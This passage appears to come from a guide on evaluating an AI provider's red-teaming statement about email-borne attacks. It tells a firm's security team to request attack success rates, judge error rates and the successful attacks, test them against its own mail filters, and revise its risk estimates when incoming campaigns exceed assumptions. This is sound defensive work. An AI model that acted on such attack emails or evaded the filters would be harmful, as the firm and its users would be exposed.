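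The firm's security team should ask the provider for details that the statement leaves out. These are the number of successes in each scenario at one, ten and 100 attempts, the judge's error rates, the results for a version with the safeguards removed, and, under a confidentiality agreement, the successful attacks themselves. The team can then send the attack emails through the firm's own mail filter and approval steps, and replace the assumed failure rate of 10% to 50% with a measured one.

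The team also has to notice when the statement stops being true. If its searches of incoming mail turn up 30 separate campaigns in the first two months, the best guess of 40 a year is no longer plausible, though the assumption of at most 200 still is. The firm should then recalculate the 53% without waiting for May.
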